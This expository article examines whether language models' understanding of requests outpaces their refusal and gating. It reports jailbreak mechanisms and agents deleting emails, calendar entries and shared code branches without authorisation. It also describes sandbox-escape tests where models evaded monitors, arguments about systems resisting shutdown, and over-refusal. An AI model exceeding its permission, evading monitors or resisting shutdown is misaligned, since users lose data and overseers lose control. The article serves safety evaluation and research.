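# Capability–safety gaps in language models: whether understanding of instructions outpaces refusal and gating

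## From a request to an action: the steps at which a model can stop

A capability–safety gap in a language model is the difference between how well the model understands requests and how reliably something stops it from complying with harmful ones. Language models are programs that predict text, one word or piece of a word at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation, and these systems can now also send emails, edit files and place orders. An assistant has to understand requests to be useful, but if nothing holds it back, the same understanding lets it carry out harmful requests efficiently. Some researchers argue that as models improve, their understanding gets better faster than the checks on it do.

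### How a chat model gets its abilities

Developers train a chat model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, starts with a network whose parameters (the numbers that determine its output) are random. Developers run text through the network and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the material at billions or trillions of examples and calls the resulting network a base model. The model learns most of what it later uses to interpret a request during pretraining, including what "sort out" tends to mean in an office, what a calendar is for, and who is likely to mind if a meeting is deleted. It also learns about many harmful things. But a base model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. The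 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally unsuited to practical use until a developer has trained them further.

That further work is post-training. It usually starts with instruction training, in which the developer trains the model to imitate good replies in example conversations. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which documents the making of a model called Evon, describes this stage as teaching the model to follow a request, give a final answer, keep a conversation going and call tools. Developers then often refine the model by training it on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better (preference tuning) and by rewarding good outputs that it generates itself (reinforcement learning).

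Safety training is the part of all this that teaches a model to decline or limit harmful help. It need not be a stage of its own, because developers can work safety examples and safety rewards into the stages they already run. OpenAI's older recipe, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it, treated every request as either safe or unsafe and taught the model to comply fully with safe ones and refuse unsafe ones outright. For GPT-5 the company changed the reward. Each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a score for safety, *s*, and a score for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

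$$r = h \cdot s$$

A detailed answer to a dangerous question scores *s* = 0 and gets no credit, however useful it is. A reply that leaves out the dangerous detail but offers something else useful keeps *s* near 1 and can still get a decent *h*.

The Allen Institute for AI published every training stage of its open model Olmo 3, so the sizes of the stages can be compared. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage aimed at skills such as mathematics and code. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in post-training, under one per cent of the pretraining figure. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that 26,706 of the preference pairs used to train the chat version, about a tenth, concern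 safety. These figures cover one model family, and tokens are a poor measure of influence, since a small set of well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. The stages also overlap, because the Olmo team deliberately put instruction data into midtraining. Still, the large imbalance is one reason to suspect that understanding and restraint might not grow together.

Some safeguards are outside the main model. A guard model is a separate model that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe. According to *Paved with True Intents* (2026), WildGuard classifies whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe and whether the response is a refusal. A developer can run a guard model on the request before the main model receives it, on the response before it reaches the user, or on an action before it takes effect.

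Software can filter a model's action before it happens because the model only writes a request, which a separate program then carries out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, describes the process. The model receives a list of tools, which are programs such as a web browser or a calendar. To use a tool, it writes a message addressed to that tool, known as a tool call. The program then runs, and its response is added to the conversation.

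Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a check between proposing a command and running it. In "auto mode", described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise. Previously, Claude Code asked the user for approval each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of those prompts. Most of them probably concern routine commands, but a rate that high suggests that many people click without reading.

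### Four steps between a request and its result

It helps to divide the path into four steps:

1. *Intent inference*: working out what a request asks for, including what it only implies.
2. *Harm recognition*: registering that the thing asked for would be harmful or is not permitted.
3. *The decision to withhold*: settling whether to go ahead, hold back, or do only part of it.
4. *The answer or action*: producing the reply or the tool call.

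The four steps are an analytical division, and a model generating one token at a time need not go through them in order. But researchers often draw similar distinctions. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, covers intent classification, harm categorisation and refusal as separate tasks. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that in agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, one ability does not guarantee the next. Agents with a broad knowledge of risks struggle to spot them in a concrete scenario, and agents that can spot a risk in a particular run often fail to operate safely anyway.

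Gating is any check, inside or outside the model, that determines whether an inferred intent may become an answer or an action. The most noticeable form is refusal, in which the model declines in words. Another form is limited help. Yuan and colleagues train their models to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. A filter that blocks a tool call is also gating, and it works even when the main model has not refused.

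A model can also stop to ask the user a question. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which tests when agents should check with their users, allows an agent four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Pochampally separates the two kinds of question because they call for different fixes. An agent that cannot tell which of two identically named files the user means needs information, while one about to delete a file permanently needs permission.

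Authorisation is permission for a particular action from someone entitled to give it, and technical access does not supply it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that an agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to do so. In their opening example, a woman asks an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox she could delete. The agent returns a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. The deleted messages were promotions and she lost nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. Harm recognition therefore has to cover missing permission as well as damage.

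Even people are often unsure where permission ends. In one of Pochampally's matched pairs, the same calendar edit follows either an instruction to move a meeting to 3 pm or an instruction to look for conflicts and report them. Across the twelve pairs of this kind, all ten models chose to act less often when the user had not asked for the action, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among the three human annotators, the share of votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Three computer-science students are a small sample, but their votes suggest that not every unrequested step should be treated as a plain failure.

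### Sorting out Ben's calendar

Suppose Ana asks a model with access to her team's calendars to "sort out" her colleague Ben's week. Ben has three clashes on Tuesday and a weekly meeting that most invitees no longer attend.

The first step, inferring intent, goes well. Ana never mentioned deleting anything, but the assistant infers from the calendar that she wants the clashes gone and that deleting four meetings would remove them. This is a reasonable guess, and quite possibly what Ana had in mind.

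Harm recognition requires facts that are not in Ana's message. Other people have accepted those meetings. Deleting them may send irreversible cancellations and may also erase any attached notes. The calendar is also Ben's, and Ana may not have the authority to cancel his appointments, even if the software lets her.

If the assistant recognises this, it should hold off on deleting, but it doesn't need to refuse. It can give limited help by listing the clashes and proposing which meetings to drop. It can also ask for authorisation, and a careful assistant would ask Ben, since Ana's approval may not be enough. OpenAI recommends similar caution even when the user explicitly asks for a deletion. In one of its examples, a user asks to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended response offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them.

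The last step is the output, either a message to Ana or a tool call to the calendar program. A gate can still stop the action here. The office could have given the assistant read-only access to other people's calendars, or a classifier could block a bulk deletion that no one requested.

Each step can also go wrong, and in more than one direction:

| Step | Ben's meetings disappear because the assistant… | The calendar stays as it was because the assistant… |
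|---|---|---|
| Intent inference | reads "sort out" as "empty" | never works out that removing meetings would resolve the clashes |
| Harm recognition | does not register that the meetings are Ben's and involve others | mistakes a trivial, permitted change for a harmful one |
| Decision to withhold | registers the problem and deletes anyway | holds back, as it should |
| Answer or action | settles on listing the meetings but calls the delete function | tries to delete them and the call fails |

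Ana sees only the outcome. If the meetings are gone, she can't tell from the empty slots whether the assistant misread her request, missed the harm, acted against its own assessment or made an error in the tool call.

Real incidents have the same ambiguity. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. Anthropic attributes a deletion of this kind both to a misinterpreted instruction, which would be a failure of intent inference, and to overeagerness, which would be a failure of gating. It defines overeagerness as understanding the user's goal but taking more initiative than the user would approve. Agents' own explanations are not much help either. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's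 entire syllabus* covers a case in which the agent blamed the loss on its own "carelessness", which could describe a failure at any of the four steps.

A model can also complete a task while exceeding its authorisation. Zhang and colleagues ran four models through 286 office, personal and technical tasks in several configurations, and scored completion separately from authorisation. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19%) also contained an action the user had not authorised. If Ana had checked only that Tuesday no longer had clashes, she would have passed every run like these.

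The untouched calendar is the harder case to interpret, because an assistant too weak to think of deleting the meetings leaves Ben's week just as a careful one would. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts statements of inability separately from refusals on grounds of harm, and notes that one reply can contain both. A model that says it cannot carry out an action but then indicates how someone could has not refused in any sense that matters for safety. An evaluator who doesn't separate inability from refusal will mistake weak models' inability for caution, and the models will then seem to become less cautious as they improve.

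Users complain about assistants that do too much and about assistants that ask too much. Among the user-reported agent failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5% involved going beyond the scope of the task, 4.2% involved taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 1.2% involved asking unnecessarily. These percentages don't measure how often each failure happens, because people are more likely to write about a lost file than about an unnecessary question. Declining a legitimate request, known as over-refusal, is also a failure.

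Investigators can sometimes identify the step that failed. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real commands that exceeded what users had authorised, it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwrite of shared history, but had mistaken something the user said for consent to that particular action. Nine cases are very few, and they concern a filter rather than the agent it monitors, but they show that a single check can recognise danger and still misjudge permission.

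The claimed capability–safety gap is that models are improving at inferring what a request implies faster than the checks on them are improving at stopping what is harmful or unauthorised. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) calls this a capability–safety scaling mismatch. If the claim is right, a later version of Ana's assistant will be more likely to see that deleting the meetings would do the job, but its likelihood of asking Ben first will not rise as much.

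## The argument that understanding grows faster than gating, premise by premise

*HARC* (2026), a paper on making refusal harder to circumvent, argues that larger models comply more often with adversarial prompts because they understand the prompts better. This is the shortest form of the argument, which in full has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Intent inference improves as a model's general capability improves.
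2. Harm recognition and gating improve more slowly.
3. A model acts on the intent it has inferred unless something stops it.
4. So more capable models turn more harmful intent into action.

Few people would dispute that intent inference improves with capability, and the evidence supports this premise. Refuting it would require models that get better at mathematics, programming and general knowledge but no better at working out what people want. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested harmful requests in several languages. In languages with little training text, two larger open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) understood substantially more requests than models of 3 to 14 billion parameters did.

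The claim that gating improves more slowly is more doubtful, partly because it compares progress on two different scales. Model families whose safety kept pace with their capability would refute it, and the results so far are mixed. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gained about 0.6 points of capability over Gemini 3 Flash and at most 0.11 points of safety. The safety scores probably reflect harm recognition more than refusal. By contrast, *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, found that harmful inputs succeeded less often against larger and newer models. Safety improved more in widely used languages than in others, so the gap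 between them grew.

The premise that models act by default rests on instruction training, which makes them comply unless a check intervenes. One exception would be a system that did nothing without approval, such as a calendar program that rejected every deletion until the calendar's owner confirmed it. The premise would also fail if understanding a harmful request were enough to make a model hold back. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives some evidence that understanding isn't enough. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 91% of harmful requests when the text stated the aim, but to only 68–71% when the model had to infer the same aims. If some of those safe responses came from failures to infer the aim, the gate was weaker than the figures suggest.

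The conclusion holds only if more capable models comply with more harmful requests than weaker ones, as they do in Google's Gemma 3 family. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports unsafe responses to 6.2% of prompts for the model with 1 billion parameters, 8.6% for 4 billion, 15.6% for 12 billion and 14.5% for 27 billion. The researchers read the responses and found that the larger model often opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. It had apparently recognised the harm but failed to withhold the content.

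### Why gating might lag behind

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why people could still get harmful answers out of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 after OpenAI and Anthropic had trained both models to refuse.

Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". Some requests bring the aims of pretraining, instruction training and safety training into conflict, and safety does not always take priority. They trace this to the training objective. OpenAI based GPT-4 on the InstructGPT method, which penalised the model for moving too far from the base model and for getting worse at predicting pretraining text. Safety training therefore involved a trade-off between safety and the model's earlier behaviour. Adding parameters or data would not remove that trade-off.

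The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. When a request resembles something in pretraining but nothing in the safety examples, the model may understand it and carry it out without the caution it learned elsewhere. Suppose a developer has trained Ana's assistant to decline explicit requests to wipe a colleague's calendar. The assistant may still treat "sort out Ben's week" as an ordinary chore, even though it understands both requests as calling for much the same deletions.

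Mismatched generalisation can get worse with scale, because a larger model understands more kinds of input and safety training has to cover all of them. Patching one kind at a time has limits. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against one family of manipulations, and the model resisted all of them in the test. It even refused a harmless request in the same style. But at least one other method still worked for each of the 32 harmful prompts in the main test set.

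Wei and colleagues suggest safety–capability parity as a remedy, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A guard model cannot flag harmful requests in a form it cannot read, though the main model may read them easily. Parity therefore depends on what the safety mechanism can understand, which a high refusal rate on familiar requests does not prove. The models in these experiments date from 2023, and the researchers could not inspect how the companies had trained them, so the two causes remain hypotheses about training that fit the observed behaviour.

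In *Unvalidated Trust*, Dominik Schwarz looks instead at the system around the model. Systems that were better at recovering an implied or disguised instruction were often also more likely to draft a way of carrying it out. He calls this a "paradox of improvement" but attributes it to system design. The system passes an inferred instruction from one stage to the next as though someone had authorised it, without checking it when the model forms it. A filter applied only to the user's message runs too early, before the model has inferred the instruction. In Ana's case, the deletions first appear in the assistant's plan. Schwarz therefore wants systems to check inferred intent again before it becomes a plan or a tool call.

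The link Schwarz observed is partly built in, since a model cannot carry out an instruction it has not recovered. He also compared different companies' models over a few weeks, which can reveal a difference between understanding and gating in one model at one time (a level gap) but cannot establish that understanding improves faster than gating as models become more capable (a growth gap). He acknowledges counterexamples, and the models' results on the same tests differed widely, which he takes as a sign that targeted hardening works. If he is right, the size of the gap depends considerably on what developers choose to build.

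### The wider dispute over capabilities and alignment

Nate Soares made a more sweeping version of the argument in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), before ChatGPT was released. He argued that an AI system's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its developers intended. He expects that at some point an AI system will become very good at fields far from anything in its training. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour will not carry over with its skills.

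Soares argues that almost any demanding training pushes a system towards general competence, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares this to a well that systems slide into. He sees no comparable pull towards using that competence for the goals developers had in mind. Competence may even work against those goals, since a system pursuing some other goal has a reason to resist being shut down. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people later used their understanding of reproduction to invent condoms.

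Soares also said that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without trouble, though he could not name the thresholds in advance. Models that answer moral questions as competently as other questions would not change it, because he expects to see them before any sharp left turn. He conceded that this position gives sceptics little reason to be persuaded until it is too late.

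*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, adds that models get corrective feedback on false beliefs that they don't get on bad values. Suppose a model has picked up the mistaken habit of starting answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2. When it tries to simulate a bridge, the result comes out wrong, and a capable model can trace the error and correct it. If a model has instead learned to make people dependent on it when its trainers wanted it to be kind, no such error appears, and whether the model changes depends on the values it already has. On this account, a misaligned model may know perfectly well what its trainers want, and training may have rewarded something slightly different.

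Critics of the evolution analogy reply that evolution could change only genes, and nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human abilities rose sharply once culture let people pass on what they had learned, and AI training has no such bottleneck to remove. Developers also adjust a model's behaviour directly, and they can reuse methods such as preference tuning when they build a better model. These points weaken the case for a sudden break, but they have less force against the feedback argument, which would hold even if progress were gradual.

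Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the reverse, on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Models can learn human values easily from pretraining because people write about values so much. Reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, are often small additions to a much larger network and seem to work well enough. A cautious judge can also treat anything uncertain as bad, while a system that has to achieve something cannot avoid uncertainty so easily. Millidge allows one important exception, which is that a much stronger model trained to maximise a judge's score could find any weak spots in the judge.

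Only parts of this dispute apply to refusal. Soares is concerned with the goals of future systems that could reshape the world, whereas a developer can read a chatbot's reply today and see whether it refused. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly distinguishes current models, whose behaviour people can still understand by reviewing it directly, from the harder problem of how models will behave where nobody can check. Many refusal failures fall between these cases, because a person would recognise the failure at once but nobody thought to test that kind of request.

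Millidge gives good reasons to expect harm recognition to improve along with understanding. They are weaker reasons to expect gating to improve, since a model can judge a request correctly and still comply, as the larger Gemma model seems to have done. Treating every uncertain request as harmful would close some of that gap but cause over-refusal. His exception also resembles the problem that safety–capability parity is supposed to solve, in which the safety check is weaker than the model.

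The feedback argument carries over best. Ana will tell the assistant if it misunderstands her, and she will probably complain if it refuses a reasonable request. But a person who wanted harmful help and got it has no reason to report a fault. Ordinary use therefore exposes misunderstandings and over-refusals more readily than it exposes harmful compliance, which developers have to look for.

### When better understanding leads to more harm

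A simple model can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Take a fixed set of harmful requests. Let *U* be the share that a system understands, and *G* the share of those understood requests that it withholds. Assume that a request does no harm if the system fails to understand it. The share of requests that end in harmful compliance, *R*, is then

$$R = U(1-G)$$

Three made-up systems show how the two quantities interact:

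| System | Understood (*U*) | Withheld, of those understood (*G*) | Harmful compliance (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Capable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Very capable | 0.99 | 0.97 | about 0.03 |

The capable system has a better gate than the weak one, letting through 10% of the harmful requests it understands instead of 20%. But it understands four and a half times as many, so harmful compliance more than doubles. To keep harmful compliance at the weak system's level, it would have had to block almost 96% of the harmful requests it understands. The very capable system understands a tenth more requests than the capable one but lets through a 70% smaller share of them, so harmful compliance falls by about two thirds.

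Harm falls between an older system and a newer one when

$$\frac{1-G_{\text{old}}}{1-G_{\text{new}}} > \frac{U_{\text{new}}}{U_{\text{old}}}$$

This follows from writing out *R* for both systems and rearranging. For *R* to fall, gate failures have to shrink by a larger factor than understanding grows. For small changes, this means the percentage fall in 1 − *G* has to exceed the percentage rise in *U*. For large changes it is safer to compare factors, because a 50% fall in failures is enough to cancel a 100% rise in understanding.

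The conclusion therefore does not follow from the premises as stated. From the weak system to the capable one, understanding gains 70 percentage points and gating gains 10. From the capable system to the very capable one, understanding gains 9 and gating gains 7. Understanding improves faster in both steps, at least in percentage points, and nothing else about the premises changes, yet harm rises in the first step and falls in the second. The argument needs a stronger premise about slower gating, namely that gate failures shrink by a smaller factor than understanding grows.

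Understanding also cannot grow indefinitely, because *U* cannot exceed 1. If a system understands 90% of harmful requests, its understanding can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, so a fall in gate failures of more than 10% will reduce harm even if it comes to understand them all. A growth gap therefore raises harm most when systems are starting to understand a kind of request, and it cannot keep raising harm from the same requests indefinitely.

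Results from Wei and colleagues illustrate both situations. When they put their 32 harmful prompts in a form that GPT-3.5 Turbo could rarely read, it complied with 3%, refused 6% and gave unclear responses to the other 91%. GPT-4 complied with 34% and refused 66%. If the unclear responses were failures to understand, *U* rose from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1 for GPT-4 while *G* stayed at about two thirds, and nearly all the extra harm came from better understanding. The comparison is rough because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one harmful answer and two refusals. With the same prompts in plain English, both models complied with only 3%. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. Both models could presumably understand most of those requests, so better gating had little extra understanding to offset.

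*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* comes closer to a direct test, because it links a model's understanding of each request to whether harm followed. Excluding copyright requests, when the smaller open-weight models received requests in other languages, they caused about as much harm as before on those they understood and less on those they did not. This is what the formula predicts if the gate stays the same and understanding drops. Across combinations of model and language, better comprehension went with more harm in the six open-weight models (a correlation of 0.42). In closed-weight models, which are available only through the developer's service, the correlation was −0.39, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.083). If it is real, a likely reason is that a model also needs to understand a request to recognise the harm in it. *G* would then rise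 with *U*, and the premise that gating lags would fail for those models.

The formula leaves out some ways capability affects harm. It counts a vague harmful answer and an expert one equally, although a stronger model's answers may be more dangerous. It also assumes that a system which understands a request and does not withhold can carry it out, but weaker models sometimes understand a task and then botch it. Misunderstanding can also cause harm when an assistant has tools. If Ana's assistant empties Ben's calendar because it misread her request, better inference of her intent would prevent the loss without any change to the gate.

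The ceiling on understanding also applies only to a fixed set of requests, whereas people looking for harmful help can choose whichever forms of request are gated most weakly. Wei and colleagues expected such forms to multiply as models learned to read and do more things, including some that GPT-4 could not yet do reliably. For each new ability, understanding starts near zero and may rise steeply before developers extend gating to cover it. Meanwhile, total harm can rise even as harm from older kinds of request falls.

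## How the gap is defined and measured

Two evaluators can test the same models and disagree about whether the capability–safety gap is growing, because the phrase covers at least three quantities.

### Level, growth and conditional gaps

A level gap describes one model at one time. In terms of the shares defined earlier, it is *U* − *G*, understanding minus gating. A growth gap compares how much the two improve from one model to the next. The conditional gap is the chance that a model complies with a harmful request, given that it understood the request:

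$$P(\text{complied} \mid \text{understood}) = 1 - G$$

For the three made-up systems in the previous section, these measures point in different directions:

| System | Level gap (*U* − *G*) | Growth gap since the previous system | Conditional gap (1 − *G*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −60 points | – | 20% |
| Capable | 0 points | 60 points | 10% |
| Very capable | 2 points | 2 points | 3% |

The level gap widens at each step, while the conditional gap shrinks. The level gap is hard to interpret because it subtracts a share of the understood requests from a share of all requests. The weak system's −60 points mostly reflect how little it understands. The conditional gap is better for judging whether restraint works once a model understands a request. The claim that understanding outpaces gating is about the growth gap.

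An evaluation that reports only an average for understanding and an average for refusal does not reveal the conditional gap. Suppose two models receive the same 100 harmful requests, and each understands 60 and refuses 40:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and refused | 40 | 0 |
| Understood and complied | 20 | 60 |
| Not understood, but refused | 0 | 40 |
| Not understood, and answered off the point | 40 | 0 |
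| **Conditional gap** | **33%** | **100%** |

Model A refuses only requests it understands. Model B refuses every request it doesn't understand, perhaps because strange wording alone triggers a refusal, and complies with all the others. Their average rates of understanding and refusal are identical because neither average measures how much the understood and refused requests overlap.

The averages do limit the overlap. If a model understands *u* requests out of 100 and refuses *r*, it both understands and refuses between max(0, *u* + *r* − 100) and min(*u*, *r*) of them. For a model that understands 95 and refuses 90, the overlap is 85 to 90, so the conditional gap is between 5% and 11%, provided the model complies with every request it understands and doesn't refuse. The uncertainty therefore shrinks as understanding approaches 100%, although even here the upper limit on the gap is twice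 the lower. Averages from different sets of requests, such as a general exam and a refusal test, set no such limits.

The remedy is to score both understanding and compliance on each request, but a bare refusal doesn't show whether the model understood. Suppose a model understands 80 requests, complies with 40 and refuses 40, and half of the refusals include nothing about what the user wanted. If the evaluator counts those 20 requests as not understood, the measured conditional gap is 40 in 60, or 67%, instead of the true 50%. The evaluator could ask the model in a separate conversation what each request meant, but a model may understand a request when asked to explain it and fail to understand it when asked to act on it.

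A conditional figure can also mislead when it appears without the overall rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert. The figure for models tested earlier was below 15%. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, so they measure how well a model evades the monitor once it tries to escape. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. Counting those, about 16% of its runs ended in an undetected escape.

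### Schwarz's paired scores

*Unvalidated Trust*, in which Schwarz describes the capability–safety scaling mismatch, comes close to measuring the conditional gap because it scores every trial on both understanding and output. Three of its five main scores matter here:

- *Decode success* means that the model correctly recovered a hidden or implied intent.
- *Interpretation escalation output* means that the model went beyond interpreting a sensitive request and produced something a person could act on, such as code or an ordered plan.
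- *Refusal or safe redirect* means that the model understood the request but declined it or offered a clearly safe alternative.

Ana's assistant would score a decode success if it wrote that "sort out" seemed to mean removing four meetings. It would also score an escalation if it wrote out the deletions in order, ready to run, and the scoring rules treated deleting Ben's meetings as sensitive. The conditional gap is the number of escalations divided by the number of decode successes, and Schwarz reports it for some of his tests.

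Separate scores for escalation and refusal are useful because many replies are neither. On one test, a model recovered the intent in all 100 trials, escalated in 77 and refused in none. Counting every reply short of escalation as a refusal would have given it a 23% refusal rate, while counting every reply other than a refusal as compliance would have given it a 100% compliance rate. Schwarz's rules don't count outlines without concrete tools or steps as escalation, and his reviewers left out borderline cases, so the escalation rate probably understates partial help.

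Between 20 August and 10 September 2025, Schwarz tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a small model that he ran locally. Single-message tests generally had 100 trials per model, and tests with longer conversations had 50. Each trial started a new conversation with the provider's default settings. Schwarz fixed the scoring rules before collecting data, and two reviewers labelled at least a fifth of the trials in each experiment. On two of the tests, all three commercial models recovered the intent in at least 99% of trials. Depending on the model, they then went further than they should have in 8% to 35% of those trials on one test and 77% to 100% on the other.

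These results are good evidence of conditional gaps in particular models, but they cannot establish a scaling trend, partly because of how Schwarz chose the models. He picked three commercial systems of roughly comparable capability to compare different companies' safeguards. All three understand almost everything, so comparing them cannot show whether escalation changes as understanding improves. Phi-3-mini is much weaker, but it also differs from the others in its developer, its training and the way he ran it, any of which could explain a different score.

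In at least one test, all 100 prompts were identical, so the trials show how consistently a model responds to that prompt but reveal little about how it would respond to others. Schwarz describes the mismatch as a non-uniform trend "in our snapshot", and the evidence for variation between providers is stronger. To estimate how much faster understanding grows than refusal and gating, an evaluator would need to give the same requests to a series of models from one developer that differ in size or generation. Tests that check only text would still miss models that refuse in words while acting through tools.

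### FAR.AI's "safety gap"

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, uses a similar term for a different comparison. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* multiplies a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. It defines the safety gap as the increase in this product when researchers remove the model's safeguards, and finds that the gap grows with model size across Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

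A model with excellent gating can still have a large safety gap in this sense. Suppose a model answers 80% of the hazardous questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, or 95% once someone has removed its safeguards. The product of accuracy and compliance rises from 0.04 to 0.76, so the safety gap is 0.72. A larger model that knew more and refused just as reliably would have a wider gap.

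FAR.AI's measure therefore estimates how much dangerous capability the safeguards hold back. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can alter it. The measure doesn't show whether an unaltered model's gating lags behind its understanding.

### When weak models look safe

FAR.AI's results also help show a floor effect, in which a model looks safe because it is too weak to do harm. Even without safeguards, the smaller Llama models scored lower on dangerous capability, partly because they had less knowledge. Weak understanding can also make a model look safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave mostly unclear answers to prompts it could rarely understand.

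Scoring only the requests that each model understood removes part of this bias but introduces another. A weak model probably understands mainly the blunt requests, which safety training is also most likely to cover. Suppose a weak model understands 20 of 100 harmful requests and withholds answers to 18 of them, so its conditional gap is 10%. A stronger model understands the same 20 and withholds answers to 19, but it also understands 70 subtler requests and withholds answers to 60 of those. Its overall conditional gap is 11 in 90, or about 12%, which makes it look worse than the weak model. On the 20 requests that both understood, however, its gap is 5%, compared with the weak model's 10%.

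Both comparisons are correct. The stronger model's gating has improved on the shared requests, where the weak model could also have done harm. But across the full set, the stronger model now complies with ten requests that the weak model could not read. An evaluator measuring growth should report both comparisons, along with refusals of legitimate requests, since a model that refused everything would have a conditional gap of zero.

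Safety scores can also improve simply because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happened. They combined results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71% for the 26 chat models in their study). They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation near 100% means the more capable of two models nearly always scores as safer, and a negative correlation means it tends to score as less safe.

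About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability or the amount of computation used in training. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models can identify everyday moral considerations, had a correlation of 82% with capability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, had correlations with capability between −28% and −43% across three sets of tests. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress.

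The contrast between those benchmarks resembles the distinction between harm recognition and gating. More capable models were better at identifying moral problems but somewhat worse at resisting manipulation. That fits a growth gap, but the floor effect could explain some of it, because the weakest models may have been unable to follow the jailbreak prompts. A rank correlation also uses only the order of the models, so it can show whether safety tends to rise or fall with capability, but not how fast either one improves.

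A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be accurate. If harm recognition improves with general ability, scores on an accurate test of it should rise with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety problem that tracks capability will probably shrink as models improve, so a developer deserves little special credit for the better score. They recommended that creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability. Some later benchmarks, including HEARSAYBENCH, score capability and safety separately, which makes it easier to spot models that gain much more of one than the other.

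### When judges make mistakes

Evaluators often use another model to judge thousands of replies, and small errors by that judge can distort a comparison between model generations. Suppose 10% of an older model's replies are harmful and 2% of a newer model's are. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies but also flags 3% of the harmless ones, the measured rates will be 11.7% for the older model and 4.7% for the newer one. The measured rate falls by a factor of only about two and a half, although the true rate fell by a factor of five.

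The distortion grows as models become safer, because false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags. This could make gating seem to lag behind understanding even when it is keeping up. Other errors make models look safer than they are. For example, the larger Gemma 3 model's ethical warnings would have misled a judge that gave too much weight to the opening of a reply.

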